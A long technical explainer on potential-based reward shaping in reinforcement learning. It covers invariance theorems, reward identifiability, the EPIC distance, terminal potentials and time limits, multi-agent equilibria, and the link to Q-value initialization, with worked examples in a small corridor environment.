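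Multiplying the task reward R by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies, and doubling R is the same as adding F = R. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about a fixed F that has to be safe for every task reward, and here F changes with R.

The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might lead to any other. Designers usually know something, for example that an agent in a grid world with unknown walls can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues proved the converse for many such cases. They describe the designer's knowledge as a list of allowed transitions, and their condition is that if a state can lead to either of two next states, two different actions can lead to them. Bounded potential-based shaping is then still the only addition that is safe for every task reward and every environment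 consistent with the list.

The corridor meets this condition because left and right lead to different cells. Each action has only one possible result, so the list of allowed transitions also determines the whole map. Knowing the map perfectly therefore does not make any other F safe for all task rewards. The small bonus was safe because the designer also knew the reward at the goal.

Jenner and colleagues also give a simple criterion for safety across task rewards. F is safe only if all policies tie when the task reward is set to 0 and F is the only reward. The bonus of 2 fails because shuttling from cell 1 earns 10.53 and going left earns nothing. Under the potentials 0, 3 and 6, every policy from cell 1 earns −3. An addition that always preserves the set of optimal policies must therefore also preserve the ranking of all other policies.

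If both the environment and the task reward are fixed, many more changes are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the states such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. The function Ψ plays the part of the new optimal values. With the bonus of 2, we can take Ψ to be 13.52, 12.8 and 12 in the three cells. Moving right gives equality everywhere. Moving left gives 12.17, 12.17 and 11.52, which are all below the required values, so the bonus is harmless. But to use this condition, a designer must already know which actions are optimal. It can certify a bonus for a solved task, while a potential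 is safe before anyone has solved anything.

### Potentials as gradients

The name "potential" comes from physics. When a hiker climbs a hill, the change in gravitational energy depends only on the starting and ending heights, not on the path. Physicists call a force with this property conservative, and every conservative force is the gradient, or slope, of some potential. Jenner and colleagues made the comparison exact for decision processes by treating γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a discounted gradient. They call a reward function conservative if all infinite paths from the same state give the same total discounted reward, and prove that a reward function is conservative exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential.

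Their proof also shows how to recover Φ from F. The potential of a state is the discounted sum of the shaping rewards along any infinite path from that state, with the sign reversed. Shuttling from cell 1 gave a sum of −3, so the potential of cell 1 is 3.

Infinite paths are awkward to check, so they also define a local test, a version of the curl from vector calculus. It compares two-step routes with the same start and end. From cell 1, the agent can go right and come back, or go left and come back. Under the potentials 0, 3 and 6, the total discounted shaping rewards for these round trips are 2.4 − 0.9 × 3.3 and −3 + 0.9 × 2.7, both equal to −0.57. Under a bonus of b for moves to the right, the totals are b and 0.9b. A single difference like this shows that the bonus is not potential-based.

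Passing the test is not always conclusive. A bonus of c for every move until the episode ends adds up to c + 0.9c on any two-step route between cells, so it passes the test in the corridor. Yet that bonus can make the agent avoid the goal if c is above 1.11. Jenner and colleagues prove that passing is conclusive if, after any two different first moves from the same state, the agent can reach a common state with one more move on each route. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that moves from cell 2 to G stays in G, and one that moves from cell 2 to cell 1 can't reach G in one more move.

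### When two reward functions count as the same

The theorem was written for designers who add rewards, but it also explains when two reward functions describe the same task. Gleave and colleagues call R_A and R_B equivalent if there is a positive number λ and a bounded potential Φ such that

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for every starting state and all transition probabilities. In the corridor, the reward function that gives 10 for entering G and 0 for all other moves is equivalent to its shaped version, even though the shaped version gives six different-looking numbers.

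This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer an expert's reward from the expert's behaviour. If the expert always goes right in the corridor, the program cannot determine whether the reward is 10 at the goal, 20 at the goal, or the version with potentials. It also cannot rule out the bonus of 2, which is not equivalent to the original reward but produces the same behaviour in this corridor. The behaviour would differ if someone opened the passage.

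Gleave and colleagues give a simpler example of the same danger. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but a program infers the order A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and the inferred reward seems right. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. Good behaviour in one environment is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

### What different kinds of data can reveal

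How much ambiguity remains depends on what the program observes. Skalse and colleagues determined this for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data from one fixed environment. Their results involve potential-based shaping and a change they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, S′-redistribution could add 100 to the reward for one and subtract 100 from the reward for the other.

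| What the program observes | Changes in the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values Q∗ | S′-redistribution |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in that environment |
| Choices of an expert who makes fewer mistakes when they cost more | Potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential-based shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states, and any change to moves the agent can never reach |
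| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential-based shaping with the same Φ in all starting states, and any change to moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of short fragments | Only changes to impossible moves |

The entries follow from the identities above. An expert who makes fewer mistakes when they would lose more return chooses according to the advantages, and potential-based shaping leaves those unchanged. This shaping does change Q∗, by −Φ, so a program that observes Q∗ can detect it. Comparisons of whole trajectories show only the difference between two returns, and shaping cancels out of that difference if both trajectories start from states with the same potential.

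Fragments reveal more because they can end anywhere. Under the original corridor reward, a move from cell 1 to cell 2 and a move back are both worth 0, so a person comparing them would choose each about half the time. Under the shaped reward they are worth 2.4 and −3.3, so the person would usually choose the first. The two rewards can therefore be distinguished by comparing fragments, even though they have the same optimal policies.

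Noise helps here. If a person makes more mistakes when two fragments are closer in value, the frequency of those mistakes indicates how far apart the fragments are, whereas error-free choices indicate only which is better. When outcomes depend on chance, an agent needs this information to weigh a small likely gain against a large unlikely one. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons of fragments are not always enough to find an optimal policy. Inferring the difference in value from mistakes requires them to follow the assumed formula exactly, which real people's mistakes are unlikely to do.

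In the fixed environment, most of the other ambiguities do no harm, since every reward that fits the data leads to an optimal policy. Using the learned reward in a different environment is riskier. Suppose the action with the two equally likely outcomes now leads to the first state 60% of the time. A reward of 100 for that state and −100 for the other used to average 0, and now it averages 20. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if S′-redistribution cannot be detected from the data, the learned expected reward could be anything for all states and actions whose transition probabilities change. Ambiguity from potential-based shaping does not cause this problem, because it is harmless under any transition probabilities.

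### Measuring the distance between rewards

A researcher who wants to know how close a learned reward is to the true one has to ignore differences that come only from scale and shaping. Gleave and colleagues designed a measure for this, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC distance. It begins by replacing each reward function R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

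Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random and independently of one another. To see why this removes shaping, suppose we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. The term γR(s′, A, S′) contributes −γΦ(s′), and −R(s, A, S′) contributes Φ(s), which together cancel the shaping. The last term removes the remaining multiples of the average potential.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. *STARC* (2023) writes this as half the distance between the standard versions after each is divided by its size. Taking the standard version removes the potential, and dividing by its size removes the scale.

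A small EPIC distance also limits how badly an agent can do. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises R_B instead of R_A, its loss under R_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward and K grows when the chosen distribution gives too little weight to transitions that the optimal policies use. The guarantee extends to environments that nobody has tested, but it can be very loose. For the corridor with its four states and two actions, a uniform distribution allows K to be as large as 32, and the distance is multiplied by 5,120 before the size of the reward even enters. A large distance does not prove that there will be a large loss either. If actions have no effect on what happens, every policy is equally good under any reward.

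The main dispute is about impossible transitions. The random states in the formula make EPIC evaluate rewards for moves the agent could never make, such as a jump from cell 0 to G. Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, since a move that is impossible in training may be possible later. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward is inaccurate on such moves because it was not trained on them. They proposed a distance that takes the environment's dynamics into account, but Jenner and colleagues point out that it still uses some transitions outside the data and that the standard version of a reward it computes may no longer be equivalent to the original.

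Jenner and colleagues prefer to choose the reward with the smallest weighted sum of squared values over the allowed transitions, among all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. Exactly one reward meets this condition, and finding it requires no values for impossible transitions. This suits comparisons within a known environment. If the environment may change to allow new transitions, the researcher still needs the learned reward's values for them, and neither method can supply reliable values for transitions without data.

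## Episode ends, time limits and several learners

When an episode stops after N moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

Only the first term depends on the policy, because the agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends. In the corridor, this term was 0 because the goal had potential 0. If a designer gives final states nonzero potentials, the optimal policy can change.

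Suppose an agent can take either of two exits from its starting state, and both end the episode. The first exit gives a reward of 10 and the second gives 8. The designer assigns a potential of 5 to the second exit and 0 to the first exit and the starting state. With γ = 0.9, the shaped return is 10 for the first exit and 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.5 for the second, so the agent now prefers the exit with the lower original reward.

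*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which two exits have rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1,000 and 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the exit with zero original reward has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

### Setting the final potential to 0

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 in any state where an episode ends. The two exits in the first example are then worth 10 and 8 again. The agent's last move cancels any shaping reward it gained or lost as the potential rose or fell earlier in the episode.

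In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last move instead. He later pointed out that this only shifts the problem back by one state. Suppose each exit has its own lobby, with potential 0 for the better exit's lobby and 5 for the other. Without a shaping reward on the last move, the route to the better exit is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the other route is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.7. If the exits have potential 0 and the last shaping reward is included, the second route loses 5 on its last move and is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (8 − 5) = 7.2, as in the original task.

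These examples do not contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which allows any potential when γ is below 1, because the theorem describes a process that never stops. If the agent stayed in the second exit forever, each further step would give a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The discounted total of these rewards is −4.5, which cancels the 4.5 the agent gained by entering. When a training program stops the episode at the exit, the agent keeps the 4.5. Bahrpeyma therefore credits the zero condition to Grześ and not to the 1999 theorem.

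### Tasks without discounting

When γ is 1, staying in a final state gives a shaping reward of Φ − Φ = 0, so it would not cancel the gain from entering that state even if the process never stopped. Grześ shows that the final states must all have the same potential in this case, though it need not be 0. He writes the task as a linear program whose variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. Apart from a constant, the shaping rewards reduce to the average potential of the final states, weighted by how often the policy ends in each one. This average is the same for all policies if the final states share one potential, but otherwise a policy can raise it by ending more often in those with high potentials.

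With discounting, giving every terminal state the same potential C can change the optimal policy unless C is 0, because the agent collects γᴺC, where N is the number of moves it takes to finish. In the earlier corridor, with a charging point to the left of cell 0, the charger is worth nothing in the task. It is one move from cell 0, and G is three. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 50 on both makes the charger worth 45 and G worth 8.1 + 36.45 = 44.55, so the agent goes to the charger.

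The corridor also fails the theorem's condition that every policy must reach the end when γ is 1, because an agent can move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. These cells have potentials of 3 and 6, so the agent's total shaping reward alternates between 3 and 0 without converging.

Grześ allows policies that never finish if the agent can reach the goal from every state and all non-goal states give negative rewards. A penalty of 1 per move would meet the second condition in the corridor. Walking from cell 0 to G would then be worth 10 − 3 = 7, while the total penalty for avoiding G would grow without limit, and no bounded potential could offset it. Alternatively, the episode can have a fixed maximum length.

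### Time limits

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of moves, wherever the agent is. Grześ treats the last state as final for that episode and sets its potential to 0. That state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. Its potential then varies between episodes, which the extension in Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) allows.

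The notes *Reward Shaping* reach the same total by subtracting the last state's potential from the reward when time runs out. The potential can depend on the time as well as the state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) also uses a correction at the last step, to keep curiosity bonuses from changing which policies are optimal.

Both treatments assume that the deadline is part of the task. If a robot's battery lasts for 50 moves, nothing after the fiftieth counts, and the best action can depend on how much time is left. But some limits exist only so that training can restart from a new position. The task would have continued, so the learner can estimate the reward it would have received after the cut-off. In Q-learning, this means keeping the term γ max Q(s′, a′) in the last update, whereas at a true end the learner replaces it with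 0.

A learner that estimates the value beyond the cut-off must keep the ordinary potential of the last state. Since shaping lowers the optimal value of s′ by Φ(s′), the correct target for the last update is

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V∗(s′) − Φ(s′)] = R + γV∗(s′) − Φ(s)

The two terms containing Φ(s′) cancel. If the designer sets Φ(s′) to 0 in the shaping reward alone, the target is too low by γΦ(s′).

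Suppose the corridor has potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and the time limit interrupts the agent just after it moves from cell 1 to cell 2. The shaped value of cell 2 is 4, so the correct target is 2.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 6. Setting the potential of cell 2 to 0 lowers the target to −3 + 3.6 = 0.6. Frequent errors of this kind can change what the agent learns. If cell 1 also had an exit with a reward of 8, that exit would be worth 5 in the shaped task. The agent would learn to prefer the exit if the time limit interrupted more than about 19% of the moves from cell 1 to cell 2.

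The potential of the last state should therefore be 0 when the learner assigns that state a value of 0, and should keep its ordinary value when the learner estimates what comes next. A program that records only that an episode stopped, and not why, doesn't have enough information to choose between the two potentials.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a model's comparisons of images and apply the zero condition by setting it to 0 at terminal states. They keep the potential below 0.9 elsewhere and give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the shaped reward for the final move to the goal is always positive. They intend this as an incentive to finish, but policy invariance does not require the cap.

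### Planners that stop before the task ends

A nonzero potential at the end can be useful in planning. A planner that looks only N moves ahead often stops in states where the task would continue, and the potential of those states can stand in for the rewards beyond its horizon. Grześ cites Eck and colleagues, who used shaping this way. Their guarantee holds only in the limit as the horizon grows, so a planner with a short horizon can still choose a different policy.

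The same issue arises in R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. R-max explores because it treats any action it has not tried often enough as leading to a state with the highest possible value. Its plans therefore stop at unknown states, and if those states have potential 0, shaping has no effect on which of them it explores first, however accurate the potential is over the known states.

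Positive potentials on unknown states help because the last term then directs R-max toward the more promising ones. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov concluded in 2008 that the potential must be at least as high as V∗ everywhere to preserve the algorithm's optimism. Grześ traced this requirement to a mistaken extra term in their calculation. He proved that optimism is preserved if unknown states have potentials of at least 0 and known final states have a potential of 0. A designer can therefore rank the unknown states without knowing an upper limit on their values.

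### A discount factor that does not match

The γ in F must also be the γ that the learner uses, as Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out. If the designer uses another number β, the shaping reward is

βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (β − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is safe, but the agent also receives (β − γ)Φ(s′) on every move. If β is greater than γ, as when F leaves out the discount factor, this term is a bonus for being in states with positive potentials. If β is less than γ, it is a penalty in those states and a bonus in states with negative potentials.

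For example, suppose an engineer using the distance-based potentials −3, −2 and −1 raises the learner's γ from 0.9 to 0.99 but leaves 0.9 in F. An agent in cell 0 that keeps moving left into the wall now earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 per move, for a discounted total of 30, while walking straight to G is worth 13.07. With 0.99 in both places, moving into the wall is worth 3 and walking to G is worth 12.80. The difference of 9.80 is the same as in the original task.

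### Equilibria with several learners

The usual model for several agents learning in the same environment is a stochastic game. It resembles an MDP, except that the next state depends on all the agents' actions and each agent has its own reward function. The best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others, so in general there is no single optimal policy to preserve.

Researchers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can increase its expected return by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria with very different returns, and in some of them the agents have to choose their actions at random.

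Potential-based shaping preserves Nash equilibria. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP in which the others are part of the environment. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of each of its policies, so its best response doesn't change. Devlin and Kudenko proved this for games that never end, whether one agent or all of them receive shaping rewards.

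In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) independently proved that potential-based shaping preserves a game's equilibria. Each agent can have its own potential, which must be 0 in terminal states. They also proved a converse, that if the shaping rewards are not potential-based, there may be a game in which an equilibrium of the shaped version is not an equilibrium of the original. Their example lets one agent control every transition, which reduces it to the three-state construction that Ng and colleagues used for a single learner.

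The terminal condition matters here too. Grześ uses a coordination game by Boutilier in which two agents start in state s₁ and the first agent chooses whether both go to s₂ or s₃. In s₂, each agent chooses action a or b. Matching actions lead to s₄ and a reward of 10, while different actions lead to s₅ and a reward of −10. From s₃, the agents always reach s₆ and receive 9.

In one equilibrium, both agents choose a in s₂, and in another, both choose b. Taking the safe route through s₃ can also be an equilibrium, because s₂ is worth 0 on average if both agents would choose at random there. Reaching s₅ every time is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could switch to the safe route.

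Grześ stops the game after two moves and gives s₅ a large potential M, with 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, reaching s₅ is then worth M − 10. If M is above 20, this is more than the reward of 10 for coordinating, so failing to coordinate becomes a new equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Devlin and Kudenko tested a version of this game in 2011 with two Q-learning agents and γ = 1. Each episode had three moves, and the third returned the agents to s₁, so every episode ended with the same potential, which is safe without discounting. The researchers ran each condition 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run. States not listed in the table had a potential or bonus of 0.

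| Extra reward | Potential or bonus | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | To coordinate, 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | s₁: 5, s₂: 10, s₄: 15 | To coordinate, 100% of the time |
| Misleading potential | s₁: 5, s₂: 10, s₅: 15 | To take the safe route |
| Bonus for entering a state | s₁: 5, s₂: 10, s₅: 30 | To fail to coordinate |

The misleading potential led the agents to the worse of the original equilibria but did not make them settle on s₅. They settled there with the bonus, because entering s₅ then gave a reward of −10 + 30 = 20, while entering s₄ gave 10. With the misleading potential, the agents settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while agents without shaping took about 29,000 to settle. With the helpful potential, the agents were more likely to coordinate after 2,000 episodes than agents without shaping ever were.

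A single Q-learning agent in a fixed environment eventually finds an optimal policy if it explores enough, so a bad potential only delays it. With several learners this guarantee no longer holds, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Devlin and Kudenko explain that shaping changes which actions an agent tries, and therefore what all the agents experience. The agents may then settle on one equilibrium before getting enough experience of a better one.

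The first rewards in the coordination game could explain this. Without shaping, choosing the same action in s₂ gives an immediate reward 20 higher than choosing different actions. The helpful potential increases this difference to 35, while the misleading one reduces it to 5 and delays the other 15 until the next move, so the agents have less immediate reason to coordinate. s₂ is worth less than the safe route until they choose the same action more than 95% of the time.

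Shaping one agent can also affect the others. Devlin and Kudenko describe a 2008 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, in which an agent with shaping led an agent without it to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

The coordination game has only two agents and six states, so it does not show how often a potential would determine the outcome in a larger system. In his 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma still gives the preservation of equilibria as the relevant guarantee for several learners. He notes that when agents share a reward, each one needs to learn how much its own actions contributed. To address this, researchers have combined potential-based shaping with difference rewards, which measure each agent's contribution.

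## What shaping changes when the optimal policy stays the same

Shaping can change how long learning takes even when it preserves the optimal policy. In the corridor, the same policy is optimal with the potentials 0, 3 and 6 as with the reversed potentials 6, 3 and 0, but the original order rewards the agent for approaching the goal and the reversed order rewards it for backing away.

### Potentials as starting values

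For an agent that learns a table of action values, shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as starting the table at different values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves this by comparing two Q-learning agents. One starts with the table Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in addition to the task reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If both agents go through the same states, actions and task rewards, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

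The table below follows four moves in the corridor, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6 and a learning rate of 1. The shaped agent's entries all start at 0.

| Move | Update with shaping | Update with raised starting values | Change in both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 2.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 → 1 | −3.3 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5.4 − 6 | −1.14 |
| 1 → 2 | 2.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 2.4 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 5.4 | 0 |
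| 2 → G | 4 + 0 − 0 | 10 + 0 − 6 | 4 |

The general proof is by induction. Let D(s, a) be the total change in an entry since the start, and suppose that D has been the same for both agents so far. On the next move, from s to s′ with task reward r, the shaped agent's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

and the other agent's error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

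Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, so it can come out of the maximum, which makes the two errors equal. Both agents multiply the error by the same learning rate, so D is still the same for both after the update. D was 0 for both at the start, so it is the same for both after every move.

The agents will also choose their moves with the same probabilities if their selection rule uses only the differences between the action values in a state. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include greedy selection, ε-greedy selection, which takes a random action with probability ε, and the Boltzmann rule, which weights each action exponentially by its value. A rule that chose actions in proportion to their values would not be advantage-based, because it would give different probabilities for values of 4 and 2 than for values of 10 and 8, even though both pairs differ by 2.

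Both agents assign a value of 0 to a terminal state, so the match also requires the potential to be 0 there. Müller and Kudenko (2025) use this to explain the zero condition that Grześ had proved, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

The result extends to Sarsa, other methods that learn from the next state's estimated value, and versions with eligibility traces, which spread each update over recently visited states. Wiewiora concluded that a designer with a finite table should initialize it with the potential instead of changing the rewards. He thought shaping might still be useful in continuous state spaces, where there is no table to initialize.

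The equivalence also explains why a potential's influence fades. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old entry, so after 22 updates the starting value has a direct weight of about 10%. Some of the potential's influence lasts longer because each update also uses the next state's entries, which had starting values of their own.

### How a potential can slow learning

Wiewiora cites 1996 work by Koenig and Simmons on how starting values affect the search for a goal. If the values start below the optimal ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In a deterministic environment, starting values that are too high keep this time polynomial. When the agent tries an action whose value is too high and finds nothing, the value falls and the agent tries something else. If the values are too low, the agent may keep choosing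 the first action that turns out slightly better than expected.

With the reversed potentials of 6, 3 and 0 in the corridor, a shaped agent behaves like an unshaped one whose entries start at those values. Suppose the agent is greedy, has a learning rate of 1, and happens to go right from cell 1 and then left from cell 2. The entry for "right" in cell 1 falls to 0.9 × 0 = 0. The other entries in cells 0 and 1 are positive and stay positive, because each update sets an entry to 0.9 times a positive number. The agent therefore never goes right from cell 1 again and never reaches the goal.

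Random exploration would get the agent unstuck, but slowly. In cell 2, the entry for "left" is now 2.7 and the entry for "right" is still 0. With ε = 0.1, the agent would take the winning step right on only one in 20 visits to cell 2 until it first succeeded. An unshaped agent that had made the same two moves would still have a table of zeros, so it would go right on half of its visits.

Learning still depends on the starting values, even with a good potential. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) prove that the ideal potential, V∗, is optimal for assigning credit, since an agent can recognise a wrong action from its immediate reward. But a Q-learning agent compares that reward with entries it has not yet corrected. Suppose the corridor has the ideal potentials and every entry starts at −10. An agent that first goes left from cell 0 hits the wall, and its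 entry becomes −0.81 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.81. The entry for going right is still −10, although its correct value is 0, so a greedy agent keeps hitting the wall while the entry for going left rises toward −8.1.

Müller and Kudenko found the same dependence in a 25 by 25 grid with V∗ as the potential. Agents whose entries started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps. With entries starting at 0, agents learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because they valued untried actions as highly as correct ones. Starting slightly below 0 solved this, because agents then valued a correct action above untried ones as soon as they tried it.

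### Adding a constant to the potential

If the designer adds a constant c to the potential of every state, the shaping reward for a move becomes

γ[Φ(s′) + c] − [Φ(s) + c] = F(s, a, s′) + (γ − 1)c

so every move pays an extra (γ − 1)c. A terminal state must keep its potential of 0, which makes the extra payment −c on the move that ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and c = −10, each ordinary move pays 1 more and the last move pays 10 more. These payments have a discounted total of 10 whether the agent finishes now, later or never, so the constant has no effect on the optimal policy.

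This differs from the bonus for staying alive because the final reward makes up for the bonuses an agent loses by finishing. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues left this correction out of their 2022 study of constant reward shifts. Their shift can therefore change the optimal policy in tasks with terminal states.

In a table, a designer can cancel c exactly by lowering every starting entry by c. A neural network's first estimates come from random weights, and Müller and Kudenko found that their untrained networks usually gave estimates between −1 and 1. Adding c to the potential lowers all the correct values by c but doesn't change these estimates. A positive c therefore makes the starting estimates too optimistic for the shaped task, and a negative c makes them more pessimistic.

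Müller and Kudenko derive a suitable shift from the agent's first updates. If every entry starts at Q₀, trying an action raises its entry only if

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, moves to a higher potential meet this condition and all other moves fail it. If ordinary moves have task reward r, adding b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to the reward for each move cancels the effect of r and Q₀. The corresponding constant is c = b / (γ − 1).

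A test of this used a square grid, a potential based on the exact distance to the goal, and γ = 0.95. When only the goal gave a reward, agents whose entries started at −1, 0 and 1 learned the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps only with shifts of b = −0.05, 0 and 0.05, respectively.

The results were less reliable when every move gave a reward of −1. The matching b was then about 1, which lowered the potential by about 20. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but other runs didn't converge. The researchers set the potential to 0 whenever an episode ended, including when it reached its limit of 250 steps. An agent that ran out of time therefore received a shaping reward of about 20 on its last move, and some agents learned to return to the place where that had happened.

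They also trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it keeps a pole upright, so the formula gives a negative b. Agents learned faster with every tested b of 0 or less than with no shaping, but barely learned with a positive b. In Mountain Car, the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it drives a car out of a valley. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1, which offsets this reward, gave the best policies. The formula predicted the direction of the shift in both tasks, though the exact size of the shift made little difference in Cart Pole.

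### The scale of the potential

Multiplying the potential by a constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it changes how strongly the agent follows the potential at first. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues write in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that learning speed depends on both the heuristic behind the potential and its scale, and that tuning the scale with trial runs uses up some of the experience that shaping was supposed to save.

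Tasks with a goal limit how large the potentials can usefully be. An agent that enters the goal from state s receives the goal's reward minus Φ(s). In the corridor with potentials of 0, 7 and 14, this is 10 − 14 = −4, so if the table entries start at 0, the first success lowers the entry for the move into the goal. With entries starting at 0, Müller and Kudenko's condition requires potentials below the goal's reward. They conclude that no choice of scale can make up for a poor match between the rewards and the starting values.

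The shaping reward can also have the wrong sign when the potential is large and changes only slightly. With γ = 0.99, an agent that improves its potential from 50 to 50.4 receives a penalty, 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.10. If the potentials are negative, an agent that falls from −50 to −50.4 receives a reward of 0.10. Grześ and Kudenko described this problem in 2009, and it affects any potential that can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

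Müller and Kudenko's remedy is an exponential potential, such as 32 raised to the power of the old potential. An improvement of δ in the old potential then multiplies the new one by 32^δ, so the shaping reward is positive whenever γ × 32^δ is above 1. For γ = 0.95, this holds for any δ above about 0.015, wherever the agent starts. Smaller improvements still receive a negative shaping reward.

### Why the potential can cancel in policy gradients

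Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of values. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, waits until the end of an episode and then adds up, over all its moves,

∇log π(a | s) × G

G is the return from that action onwards. ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that most increases the probability of action a in state s. Actions with high returns therefore become more likely.

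Potential-based shaping changes the return G from state s to G − Φ(s), provided that the potential is 0 at the end of the episode. The extra term doesn't change the average update. The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so ∇log π(a | s) averages to 0 over the actions the policy takes there, and multiplying it by Φ(s) still gives 0. An appendix to *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on recovering rewards from demonstrations, proves this for γ = 1. There the potential serves as a baseline, a number subtracted from the return to make the updates less noisy.

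We can see this in cell 2 of the corridor for a policy that goes left or right with equal probability everywhere. Going right returns 10, and going left returns 4.72 on average. If the policy's parameter in this cell is the log-odds of going right, ∇log π is 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left.

| Potential of cell 2 | Update after right | Average update after left | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
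| 0 | 5 | −2.36 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.32 |
| 7.36 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 30 | −10 | 12.64 | 1.32 |

On average, the updates move the policy toward "right" by the same amount in every row. A potential close to 7.36, the policy's own value in cell 2, makes the updates less noisy, so the agent needs fewer episodes to learn to move right. A potential of 30 makes them much noisier.

Even this benefit disappears if the agent already learns a good baseline. Most implementations subtract an estimate of the policy's value, V(s). In the shaped task, the correct estimate is V(s) − Φ(s), and

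[G − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = G − V(s)

so the potential drops out of every single update and not just the average. This depends on having the full return. If a program stops after T moves and ignores what would have followed, the term γᵀΦ(last state), which Jenner and colleagues include in the shaped return, can remain. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) warn of a bias that arises when programs use a finite horizon.

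The potential does affect learning when the agent bootstraps, that is, when it uses an estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards still to come. A part of the program called the critic supplies this estimate, V̂. After one move, the agent judges its action by

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

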